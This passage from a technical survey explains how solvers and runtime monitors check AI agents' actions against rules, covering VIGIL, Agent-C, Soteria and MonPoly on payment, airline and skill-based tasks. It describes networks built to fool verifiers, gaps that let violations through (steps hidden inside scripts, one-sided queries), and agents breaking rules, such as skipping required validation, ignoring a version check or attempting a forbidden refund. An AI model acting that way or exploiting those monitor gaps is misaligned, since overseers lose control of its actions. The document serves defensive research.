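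A saboteur can use such a sum to make a network behave one way on the verifier's machine and another way in deployment. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. The networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues show this isn't enough, because the deployed network may round differently. Covering every order of operations the hardware might use is much harder computationally.

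Without deliberate sabotage, rounding errors matter mostly when an output is very close to the limit a property sets. For the property "y is never negative", y is exactly 0 at x = 1, and in a larger network a rounding error could push such an output just below zero. VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 to deal with these cases. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as right. A counterexample must now meet the input conditions exactly. If its output meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

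An engineer can guard against ordinary rounding errors by proving a stricter property, such as "y is at least 0.001", provided the margin is larger than any rounding error. This doesn't work for a network like the one Szász and colleagues built, where a tiny rounding difference causes a large change in the output.

### Why language models are harder

*BEAVER* (2025) states that researchers generally consider sound verification of large language models infeasible because of their size. Their structure adds to the difficulty. An attention layer, which determines how much each word affects the others, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. A solver has the same difficulty with a cap on amount × rate when both are unknown, but in an attention layer the problem is repeated across hundreds of dimensions.

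The number of possible inputs adds to the problem. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are therefore about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens, and an invoice may have hundreds of tokens.

The second obstacle is that most of the properties people care about have no formula, which unlimited computing power would not change. The payments firm would like a proof that no invoice can trick the model into paying a criminal. The solver would need a definition of "trick" and a description of every possible malicious invoice, and nobody can supply either.

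Researchers instead prove properties like the one checked for the sentence classifiers in the table. These classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with typing errors and different wordings, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. They drew the smallest box containing those points and asked whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere inside it. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

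The proofs cover a network of about 4,000 parameters but not the much larger model that produces its inputs. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces, so the 662 refutations don't mean that 662 sentences can fool the classifier.

### Proofs about transformers

Proofs about transformers exist for very small models or narrow claims. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. The proofs are shorter because they use an understanding of how the trained network works, but the approximation errors build up.

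*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used a solver on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters that closes quotation marks and brackets. Each task had 128 possible inputs. Encoding a model the size of GPT-2 directly was intractable, so Somani rebuilt part of it by removing a normalisation step that involves division, replacing an attention component with a short program, and keeping a circuit with only three connections. The verifier proved in 67 seconds that this circuit chooses correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on 1,280 listed prompts, and that small changes to its final internal values don't alter the choice.

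Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have established the first result, but the second needs a proof because it covers infinitely many changes. Neither result is about the original model, and Somani kept a counterexample from outside the list. The rest of the network also has another way to reach the answer. The full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the prompts when the attention components Somani had selected for replacement were switched off. A proof about the circuit therefore leaves much of how the model reaches its answer unexplained.

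In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 itself, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next token when the numbers that represent the input tokens change slightly. They certified that it does for 45 of 50 inputs when considering only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when considering the full vocabulary. The permitted change was at most 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, too small to turn one token into another. The calculation also relies on an error estimated from samples and doubled for safety, so the result is weaker than a strict proof.

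The guarantee is even weaker for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a Lean-checked theorem about how errors add up across layers, but it measures the sizes of those errors on a set of test prompts. It explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs.

Another approach leaves the weights out of the formula. *BEAVER* takes one prompt and explores the possible responses token by token to compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the response satisfies a property that a program can check. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) likewise treats text generation as a sequence of random steps and checks formulas about their probabilities. For the payments agent, such a tool might show that after a given prompt the model proposes a transfer above 2,500 dollars with a probability of at most 0.1 percent. This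 result would apply only to that prompt, so the calculation would have to be repeated for the next invoice.

### Why agent checks look at actions

For a small controller, a proof about the network can be worth the effort because the network takes a few measurements as input, its output is the action, and engineers can often write down which actions are unsafe. ACAS Xu and the drone controllers fit this description.

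A payments agent reads free text, but it can move money only through `transfer`, which takes a payee and an amount. A firm can guarantee R1 with one comparison on that amount, instead of proving something about billions of weights and every possible invoice. The check keeps working when the firm switches models, whereas a proof about the weights would have to be redone after every update. Many firms couldn't attempt such a proof, because they rent access to a model and never receive its weights.

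Checking actions doesn't stop the model from repeatedly proposing forbidden transfers, or explain why it proposes them. A proof about the weights might have ruled those proposals out. But to satisfy R1, the firm only needs to stop the money from leaving, and the payment server can do that without any information about the neural network.

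## Checking proposed actions and recorded runs with a solver

Several recent systems check rules such as R2 and R3, which depend on earlier events, by running a solver while the agent works. The solver takes the rules and the facts of the run and determines whether they are consistent.

### One proposed call

Take event 8 of the afternoon's trace, the 1,200-dollar transfer to Mill Supplies. When the agent proposes it, the session's total is 4,300 dollars. The checker substitutes both numbers into R3:

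total = 4300

amount = 1200

total + amount ≤ 5000

No assignment satisfies all three lines, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the checker blocks the call. For a transfer of 600 dollars, the solver would return "satisfiable" and the call would go through. Here "unsatisfiable" means the call violates the rule, because the checker asserts the rule itself, whereas before deployment the engineer asserted a violation and hoped for "unsatisfiable".

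If every value is known, the checker could equally well assert the negation of the rule and reverse the answers. The choice matters when a value is missing. Suppose the record contains the manager's approval for Mill Supplies but not its time. R2 requires the approval to be at most 60 minutes old. If the checker asserts R2, the solver can set the age to 5 minutes and answer "satisfiable". If the checker asserts that R2 fails, the solver can set the age to 90 minutes and again answer "satisfiable". A careful checker runs both queries:

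| Can the rule hold, given the facts? | Can the rule fail, given the facts? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | kept |
| no | yes | broken |
| yes | yes | unknown |
| no | no | the recorded facts contradict one another |

*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) uses this pair of queries to rule out verdicts. A checker that runs only the first query lets the call through in the "unknown" case and reports a contradictory record as a violation.

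### An airline agent behind Z3

Winston and colleagues, who needed four attempts to translate their airline policy, run only the first query. For each tool, an expert lists the variables that matter and one condition that must be able to hold, such as "cancellation allowed". When the agent proposes a call, a language model reads the conversation and the call's arguments and fills in the variables. The checker adds these values to the policy, asserts the condition and runs Z3. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", the checker blocks the call, adds the unsatisfiable core to the prompt and lets the agent retry, up to three times.

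The test used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must resolve the customer's request while following a written policy. The airline part has 50 tasks and 13 tools. GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent, and each task ran four times.

About half of the agent's write calls, which change the airline's data, were invalid without the checker, compared with 29 percent with it. The agent also made somewhat fewer correct write calls with the checker. Its success rate on whole tasks improved only slightly, but it became more consistent. The benchmark measures the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. As k rose from one to four, that chance fell by 26 percent with the checker and by 40 percent without it.

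An invalid rate of 29 percent is high for calls that have passed a solver. Winston and colleagues appear to compare calls with the ones the benchmark expects, so some invalid calls may be mistakes that no policy forbids, such as booking the wrong flight. But the language model can also extract a wrong value, in which case Z3 reasons correctly from a false fact. Z3 can also fill in any unspecified value with one that lets the call pass, as it did under the loose "if" rule about cancellations. Winston and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining errors came from each cause.

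### Unfolding a trace

For a rule about order, the checker has to turn words such as "once" into ordinary logic. Here is a short session that breaks R2:

| Event | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:20 | The manager approves $1,900 for Delta Freight |
| 2 | 14:25 | The agent requests a transfer of $1,900 to Delta Freight |
| 3 | 14:31 | The agent requests a transfer of $1,200 to Mill Supplies |

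On a finite trace, "always" becomes an "and" over all the events, and "once" becomes an "or" over the events so far. Let match(i, j) mean that event i is an approval for the same payee and amount as event j, at most 60 minutes before it. In its original form, R2 unfolds into three conditions, all of which must hold:

C1: transfer(1) → false

C2: transfer(2) → match(1, 2)

C3: transfer(3) → match(1, 3) or match(2, 3)

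C1 ends in "false" because no earlier event could supply the approval. (Strictly, "once" includes the present event, but no event is both a transfer and an approval.)

The checker then adds the facts. Event 1 isn't a transfer, so C1 holds. Event 1 approves event 2, so C2 holds. Event 3 is a transfer, but event 1 approves a different payee and amount, and event 2 isn't an approval. Both halves of the "or" in C3 are therefore false, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

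If the checker treats the facts as fixed and looks for conditions that contradict them, the minimal core contains only C3. C3 is the condition on event 3, so it identifies the call to block. The checker can also label the facts and include them in the core, which then shows why the call failed. A minimal core needs only one mismatch between events 1 and 3, so it may list the payees and omit the amounts. An agent that corrected only the payee would then fail again.

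The minimal core from each query also includes only one offending call, even if two transfers lack approvals. This is a drawback when an auditor reads an old log, but it hardly matters at an enforcement point, because the checker stops the first bad transfer before the agent can make a second.

The other temporal operators unfold in the same way. "Eventually" becomes an "or" over this event and the later ones. "p since q" becomes an "or" over the events where q held, and each case also requires that p held at every event after that one. The formulas can get long. R2 compares each event with every earlier one, which takes three comparisons for three events and 499,500 for a thousand. A monitor that updates a small summary after each event avoids this growth.

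### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. A skill's documentation often contains rules, but usually nothing enforces them.

In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video to find moving objects. It estimated the camera's own motion, used the estimate to separate moving objects from the background, and ran a format checker on the final file. The rules required the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but it never did. Each call was well formed and the final file passed the format check, so a filter that checked one call at a time would have missed the violation. VIGIL's rule requires an earlier step to validate the same value that a later step uses, much as R2 requires an approval for the same payee.

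VIGIL first converts the raw calls into typed events, each with an action, named arguments, a status and a shortened output. Then Claude Opus 4.6 translates the skill's rules into VIGIL's policy language, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. Finally, Z3 checks each rule with a separate query. VIGIL treats the trace as complete, so it counts any validation missing from the trace as not having taken place.

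Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without. They compared it with AgentSpec, which evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the action that triggers it, and Progent, which turns a policy into permissions for individual calls. They also had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the whole trace directly.

| System | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Harmless runs flagged (of 80) |
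|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The judge missed 24 violations, but it raised fewer false alarms than VIGIL. A judge would probably do better today because stronger models have come out since. The selection of runs also favours a checker that reads traces, because Li and colleagues kept a violating run only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events from the trace.

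VIGIL has almost no lead when a single call is enough to reveal the violation. On 629 runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in what an agent reads, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34. On SafeAgentBench, which tests household-robot planning and similar tasks, VIGIL and AgentSpec performed almost equally.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of VIGIL to measure how much each contributed. Without the step that extracts arguments from commands and scripts, the share of violations caught fell from 95.8 to 63.9 percent. Without the structured form that guides the translation, it was 90.3 percent. Both reduced versions still used the Z3 solver, so the experiment doesn't show how much the solver contributes.

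The solver accounts for little of the running time. VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per trace, including 4.05 for the language model's translation and 0.27 for the verification stage. A firm could remove most of the delay by translating each skill's rules once and reusing the result.

VIGIL's errors are mainly of two kinds, and a better solver would fix neither. First, it misses steps hidden inside a script. In one run, the agent called `secure_archive.py`, which created an unencrypted archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between those steps, but the trace contained only the call to the script. Second, it raises false alarms when the language model mistranslates a rule. One skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

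VIGIL also checked 216 runs of skills that companies and open-source projects distribute. It raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them as violations. The runs replaced outside programs with stand-ins that only logged commands, so VIGIL identified calls it would have blocked but didn't block any live ones. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line tool was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent's version check didn't return an acceptable result, but the agent ran the tool anyway.

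Other cases exposed gaps in the skills themselves. NVIDIA's skills set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs, and an agent kept resubmitting them to expensive graphics processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. In another case, an agent using software-testing skills from the security company Trail of Bits turned on a memory-error detector that needs a huge address space, but left in place memory limits that can silently spoil the tests. The skills didn't state the address-space requirement as a rule across tools, so Li and colleagues derived one from the detector's documentation.

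### Solving while the model generates

If a checker unfolds R4 over only the events recorded so far, it flags every new transfer as a violation, because the receipt comes later. VIGIL checks such rules only after the run ends. Agent-C, the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, lets the solver fill in the rest of the trace with any events, provided that the run eventually ends. A call passes if at least one continuation satisfies all the rules.

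This is again the query that lets the solver choose favourable values. That makes sense here because the agent can still choose the unknown events, whereas it can't change an approval's age, which depends on when the manager gave it.

Because Agent-C leaves future events open, it can also detect actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose one rule requires a receipt after every transfer and another forbids receipts to Delta Freight. A transfer to Delta Freight breaks neither rule when the agent proposes it, but no later sequence of events can satisfy both. Agent-C would block the transfer, while a checker that evaluated only past events would allow it.

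The disadvantage is that the formulas now contain quantifiers over future positions, which can make a solver return "unknown". Agent-C accepts a call only if Z3 returns "satisfiable", so it also rejects the call if the answer is "unknown". When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker and checks again. If a receipt is still missing, Agent-C can't make the model send it, and the run ends with an error status.

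Rules can also refer to data outside the trace, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers provide. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid for by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its instructions forbade it. Agent-C looked up the original payment method, and the agent then refused the refund and passed the case to a person.

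With an open-weight model, Agent-C checks each tool call as the model generates it. The model generates the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and Agent-C checks each argument's type. Once the call is complete, Z3 checks it against the rules. If the call fails, Agent-C erases it and has the model generate another from that point. Companies that rent out their models don't expose the token probabilities needed for this, so with those models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again when a call fails.

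On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, backtracking reduced the average output per invocation from 600 to 359 tokens and the input from 5,437 to 4,156. The agent also completed 42.1 percent of the tasks with backtracking, compared with 36.5 percent when Agent-C prompted it again.

The main tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy, and utility is the share that also complete the task. With Agent-C, conformance was 100 percent in every row of this table:

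| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Utility without | Utility with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The gain in utility is large for the weaker model and small for the stronger ones. AgentSpec had slightly higher utility than Agent-C on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, at 38.7 percent, but only 79.3 percent of its runs followed the policy. Agent-C's perfect conformance is not very surprising, because a working gate should score 100 percent on the rules it enforces.

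The published baselines differ. The project page, *Agent-C* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives retail conformance without the checker as 77.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7 percent for GPT-5, well below the table's figures. The abstract of the conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* repeats these lower numbers. The abstract's utility figures, which rise from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Sonnet and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5, match the table if one averages over all 165 tasks. The size of the conformance improvement is therefore uncertain, though both versions report 100 percent conformance with Agent-C.

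In a further 34 tasks, the user wanted something forbidden, such as cancelling another customer's order. Agent-C prevented the harmful outcome in all of them. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds under Agent-C, compared with 333 without any checker and 409 with AgentSpec. Memory use rose by only about 2 gigabytes, to 69.7.

### Whether the check needs a solver

In the three-event session, the facts determined whether each part of C1, C2 and C3 was true, so Z3 had no values to choose and only evaluated those parts. A short program could have done the same by looping over the events. VIGIL's queries also require only evaluation, because VIGIL treats the recorded facts as complete. Kallwies and colleagues likewise note that, for rules about the past, their method reduces to substitution and evaluation when all the inputs are known.

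*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built on this principle. The system uses Z3 to verify a plan before the agent acts, when the tool results are still unknown. During the run, a monitor checks the trace against the rules without a solver. The 98 rules cover mostly the same properties as Agent-C's, including the order of calls and where values came from. On 207 tasks with four models, every run conformed to the rules.

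The monitor produced that result. On 50 airline tasks, verified plans alone left 12 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash, because the agents didn't always follow their plans. Adding the monitor reduced both counts to zero. It also cut the median time per step from about 2.5 seconds to 1 second, since the agents spent less time on unproductive calls.

Winston and colleagues need a solver partly because rules that use only "if" leave some conditions open, and the solver has to search for a consistent answer. Defining every condition with "if and only if" in terms of known facts would close the loophole for old bookings and let the checker evaluate each condition directly, without a solver.

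A payments firm with complete records can therefore check all four of its requirements without a solver. When a record has gaps, a monitor can track the range of possible totals, as in the earlier example of R3 with a missing event. A solver can sometimes reach a verdict when the range alone is inconclusive.

Kallwies and colleagues illustrate this with a monitor for a computer's processor load. The last three readings may add up to at most 15. The monitor keeps a running total by adding each new reading and subtracting the one that drops out. It loses the first reading, which is known only to lie between 1 and 5, and then receives 4, 5 and 7. If the monitor tracks only the range of the total, it gets 12 to 20 after the fourth reading and can't decide. A symbolic monitor calls the missing reading x and computes:

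(x + 4 + 5) + 7 − x = 16

The limit is broken whatever x was. Re-adding the last three readings would also give 16, but the monitor's author would have to think of doing so. In a test on heartbeat recordings, monitors that tracked ranges never recovered from even a short gap, while the symbolic monitor did.

Each gap adds an unknown, so the formula can grow as the run goes on. Kallwies and colleagues prove that a monitor can summarise its history in a fixed amount of memory if the rules use only true-or-false values or only linear equations. A fixed amount of memory isn't enough in general for rules that combine the two. R3 combines them because it adds up amounts and compares the sum with a cap.

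Explanations are a weaker reason to use a solver. The monitor built by He and colleagues can already instruct an airline agent to check, before it cancels a reservation, whether any flights have been flown. It doesn't need an unsatisfiable core for this because it identifies which rule was false. Winston and colleagues included the core in the retry prompt but didn't test whether this helped more than a plain refusal.

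An unsatisfiable core is more useful when no single rule causes the conflict. Suppose the agent proposes sending 2,480 dollars abroad before the bank has quoted its fee. One rule caps the amount plus the fee at 2,500 dollars, and the bank's terms set the fee at 2 percent or more. The cap leaves at most 20 dollars for the fee, but the bank's terms require at least 49.60 dollars, so no fee satisfies both. An evaluator can't give a verdict without a value for the fee. A solver blocks the transfer, and the core contains the cap, the bank's terms and the amount.

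## Building a monitor from a temporal formula

To check a rule such as R2, a runtime monitor keeps a summary of the past and updates it after each event instead of going back over the whole trace.

### One step at a time

The update for "once p" is the simplest. The formula is true now if p is true now, or if "once p" was already true at the previous event:

once(now) = p(now) or once(before)

"p since q" takes a little more thought. If q holds now, the formula is true, because there is no later event at which p could have failed. If q doesn't hold now, it must have held earlier, and p must have held at every event after that, including this one. Everything up to the previous event is just "p since q" evaluated there, so:

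since(now) = q(now) or (p(now) and since(before))

At the first event there is no "before", and the monitor uses false. Here is "no receipt to Harbor Printing since a completed transfer to Harbor Printing" on the first five events of the afternoon's trace:

| Event | Transfer to Harbor? | Receipt to Harbor? | since(before) | since(now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | false | false |
| 2 | no | no | false | false |
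| 3 | yes | no | false | true |
| 4 | no | yes | true | false |
| 5 | no | no | false | false |

A receipt is outstanding after event 3 but not after event 4. The monitor needed only one bit from the previous event to compute this.

A monitor can evaluate a long formula by evaluating its parts, starting with the smallest. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) describes a generator that turns a past-time formula into a program that does this. The program has two rows of bits, one for the values of all the parts at the previous event and one for their values now. After each event, it copies the second row over the first. The program needs two bits per part, so the paper's worked example, which has nine parts, needs 18 bits however long the trace is. The running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula.

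Tools differ on what "previously p" means at the first event. Havelund and Roşu give it the value of p at that event, as if nothing had changed before monitoring began, because a monitor may start in the middle of a run. In MFOTL, "previously p" is false at the first event. An engineer who moves a formula between tools should check which meaning each tool uses.

### Adding a clock and data

A monitor for R2 can't store its state in a fixed number of bits. Each combination of payee and amount needs its own "once", the firm can't list all the combinations in advance, and the monitor also has to track how old each approval is.

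MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded attacks, replaces the bit with a table. The method comes from Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*. For "once within 1 hour, approved(p, a)", each row contains a payee, an amount and an age. At every event, the monitor does the following:

1. It adds the time since the previous event to every age.
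2. It deletes the rows that are now more than 60 minutes old.
3. If the event is an approval, it adds a row with age 0.
4. If the event is a transfer, it looks for a row with the same payee and amount.

Here is R2, in its original form, on a new trace:

| Time | Event | Rows after the update | R2 at this event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Approval: Acme, $2,000 | Acme, $2,000, 0 min | holds |
| 09:20 | Transfer: Acme, $2,000 | Acme, $2,000, 20 min | holds |
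| 10:15 | Transfer: Acme, $2,000 | none | fails: the approval is 75 minutes old |
| 10:20 | Approval: Birch, $1,500 | Birch, $1,500, 0 min | holds |
| 10:25 | Transfer: Acme, $1,500 | Birch, $1,500, 5 min | fails: the payee differs |

At 10:15 the monitor deletes Acme's row before it looks for a match. At 10:25 it finds a recent approval for the right amount, but for Birch.

A second transfer to Acme at 09:50 would have passed, because the first one left the row in place. To check the repaired R2, "(no completed(p, a)) since within 1 hour, approved(p, a)", the monitor must also delete the matching row when a transfer completes. This step applies the clause "p(now) and since(before)" to each row separately.

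The window determines how much the monitor must store. For R2, only the newest approval for each payee and amount matters, so the table has at most one row per approval in the past hour. If the firm also requires a ten-minute wait after an approval, the monitor has to keep older approvals too. For example, if the manager approves the same payment at 09:00 and 09:30, the monitor needs the first approval to permit a transfer at 09:35, because the second is less than ten minutes old. It needs the second to permit a transfer at 10:20, because the first has expired by then. Without an upper limit on age, the table keeps a row for every combination of payee and amount the manager has ever approved.

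Basin and colleagues prove that their monitor's memory use is at most polynomial in the amount of data in the trace so far, if the number of successive time points sharing one timestamp is bounded. This is a much weaker guarantee than 18 bits. For formulas with time windows but no data, a monitor can store sets of time intervals instead of rows, and *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) notes that these sets also vary in size. But long windows don't necessarily make a monitor slow. In tests on million-step traces in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019), the running times of MonPoly and another tool, Reelay, stayed nearly constant as the time limits varied.

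### Writing R2 for MonPoly

MonPoly looks for violations, so the engineer gives it the negation of the rule and leaves out "always" and "for every":

```
transfer(p,a) AND NOT (ONCE[0,60m] approved(p,a))
```

At each point in the log, MonPoly prints the values of p and a that make this true. On the trace above, it would report Acme and 2,000 at 10:15, and Acme and 1,500 at 10:25.

The order of the parts matters because MonPoly stores every intermediate result as a finite table. It rejects `NOT (ONCE[0,60m] approved(p,a))` by itself, since infinitely many payees and amounts satisfy it. Joined to `transfer(p,a)`, the condition applies only to the transfers in the current event. If the log also records which manager m gave each approval, the engineer might write `approved(m,p,a)`. MonPoly would reject that formula for the same reason, because infinitely many values of m did not approve the payment.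 The engineer has to write instead that no manager exists who approved it.

R3 needs a sum. MonPoly supports sums, but its tables drop duplicate rows, so equal payments would count only once. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) includes each event's position in the log in a similar rule about withdrawals, so two withdrawals of 6,000 dollars by the same customer get different rows.

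MonPoly also accepts rules about the future if they have a deadline, such as "a receipt follows within ten minutes". It delays the verdict until it reads a timestamp past the deadline. If an agent produced no more events after a transfer, the verdict would stay pending, so the recorder should also write an event at regular intervals.

Monitors can have bugs, just as solvers can. VeriMon is a counterpart to MonPoly with a formally verified core. Kekatos and colleagues also ran VeriMon and DejaVu, an independently developed monitor, on their attack logs, and all three monitors raised the same alarms. That comparison covered only rules without time limits. DejaVu doesn't support time windows without an extension, so the standard version couldn't check R2.

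### What the rest of the run must satisfy

R4 without its deadline, "every transfer is eventually followed by a receipt", can't be evaluated when the transfer happens. One way to monitor such a formula is to rewrite it after each event into a formula that the rest of the run must satisfy. "Eventually q" becomes "true" if q holds now and otherwise stays as it is. "Always p" stays in force, and the monitor adds whatever p now requires of later events. For transfers and receipts to a single payee, the rewriting goes like this:

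| Event | What the rest of the run must satisfy |
|---|---|
| approval | always (transfer → eventually receipt) |
| transfer | always (transfer → eventually receipt), and eventually receipt |
| transfer | always (transfer → eventually receipt), and eventually receipt |
| receipt | always (transfer → eventually receipt) |

The second transfer would add another copy of "eventually receipt", but the monitor removes duplicates so that the formula doesn't grow.

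Only two different formulas ever appear in the right-hand column. An engineer can work them out in advance and store them as an automaton, a set of states with a rule for which state each event leads to. The monitor then needs to store only the current state.

Rewriting can be slow to detect a contradiction. Suppose again that one rule requires a receipt after every transfer and another forbids receipts to Delta Freight. After a transfer to Delta Freight, the rest of the run must satisfy both "eventually a receipt" and "never a receipt". No run can do this, but each event without a receipt leaves both formulas unchanged, so the monitor reports no violation. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) use rewriting in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* and acknowledge that it can report a violation later than the earliest possible moment.

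Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, avoid the delay by doing more work before the run. They build one automaton that accepts the infinite traces that satisfy the formula and another that accepts those that violate it. For each state of each automaton, they check whether any infinite trace leads to acceptance from there, and discard the states with none. The monitor then follows both automata and gives one of three verdicts:

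- "Broken", if the automaton for satisfying traces has no state left. No continuation can satisfy the formula.
- "Kept", if the automaton for violating traces has no state left. Every continuation satisfies the formula.
- "Undecided", if both have states left.

In the Delta Freight example, this monitor reports "broken" at the transfer. In the worst case, the size of the combined automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. But for 54 formulas that Bauer and colleagues took from a survey of real specifications, the automaton had about as many states as the formula had symbols.

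### Formulas that never get a verdict

Bauer and colleagues illustrate the three verdicts with the rule that no thread in a C++ program may start until initialisation has finished. The verdict is "undecided" at first. It becomes "broken" if a thread starts too early, or "kept" once initialisation finishes. The monitor can then be switched off.

R1 is different because the next transfer could always be too large. As long as the run can continue, a monitor for R1 can report only "undecided" or "broken", so an agent that follows the rule keeps getting "undecided". This does no harm at an enforcement point, because the monitor only has to catch the event that would break the rule.

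A monitor watching an unending run can never give either final verdict on "every request is eventually answered". At any point, the system could still satisfy the formula by answering every open and later request, or violate it by receiving one more request and never answering it. Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if no finite trace puts a final verdict permanently out of reach, and this formula fails that test from the first event. The same problem affected 43 of the 97 usable formulas from the survey, each of which produced a monitor with a single state that always outputs "undecided" (a later passage in the paper gives 44).

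Monitors also work for some properties that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor can report that "eventually q" is satisfied as soon as q happens. A formula can be monitorable even if some infinite traces satisfy or violate it without the monitor ever reaching a verdict. One example is "either p or q holds until r happens, or p holds forever". If r never happens, the formula is true when p holds at every event and false when only q holds at every event, but the monitor outputs "undecided" throughout both runs. The formula is still monitorable because an r at any point in either run would settle it.

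### When the trace ends

Agents' sessions end, which removes most of this difficulty. Xiao and colleagues use a temporal logic for finite traces and split "undecided" into two provisional verdicts, based on whether the formula would be true or false if the trace stopped now. On the afternoon's trace, the rule about receipts is provisionally kept after event 4 and provisionally broken after event 6, because Delta Freight's receipt is outstanding. The provisional verdict becomes final when the session ends.

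If the agent's process crashes and the log stops, the verdict on a missing receipt stays provisionally broken indefinitely. The firm should therefore also record a crash, or an hour without activity, as the end of a session.

Some formulas also change meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite run, "always, eventually p" requires p to hold infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires only that p hold at the last event, because no later event exists that could satisfy "eventually p". An engineer who copies such a formula from a textbook on server software may therefore check a much weaker property than the original.

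### A margin for physical systems

For a robot or a vehicle, it is useful to know how close a rule came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators with time windows to measured quantities such as distance or speed. Besides a true-or-false verdict, it gives a numerical margin, often called robustness, which is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. (A margin of exactly zero leaves the verdict open.)

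The margin of "distance ≥ 2" is the distance minus 2. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose a delivery robot must stay at least 2 metres from people, and its sensor takes a reading every second:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
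| Distance (metres) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Distance minus 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The margin of "always, distance ≥ 2" over these readings is 0.4 metres, the smallest number in the bottom row. The verdict is still correct if every reading is wrong by less than 0.4 metres, but it is not reliable if the sensor can be off by half a metre.

A second rule might require that whenever the robot comes within 3 metres of a person, it is at least 4 metres away again within 2 seconds. The formula is "always (distance ≥ 3, or eventually within 2 seconds, distance ≥ 4)". At second 2, the first half has a margin of 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. The second half's margin is the largest of −1.6, −1.1 and 0.1, which is 0.1. The "or" takes the larger of the two halves' margins, 0.1. No other second has a smaller margin, so the whole rule holds by 10 centimetres.

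Neither margin covers the time between readings, when the robot may have come closer. A rule that combines metres with degrees or kilometres per hour also needs scaling, because otherwise its margin is the smaller or larger of two numbers in different units.

### Faults of the agent and of its environment

Suppose the agent tries to send Delta Freight's receipt and the mail server rejects it. R4 is broken when the session ends, but the agent did what it could. In ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, a rule is a contract with two formulas. The assumption describes what the environment must do, and the guarantee describes what the agent must do in return. Here the assumption could be "the mail server accepts every receipt" and the guarantee could be R4.

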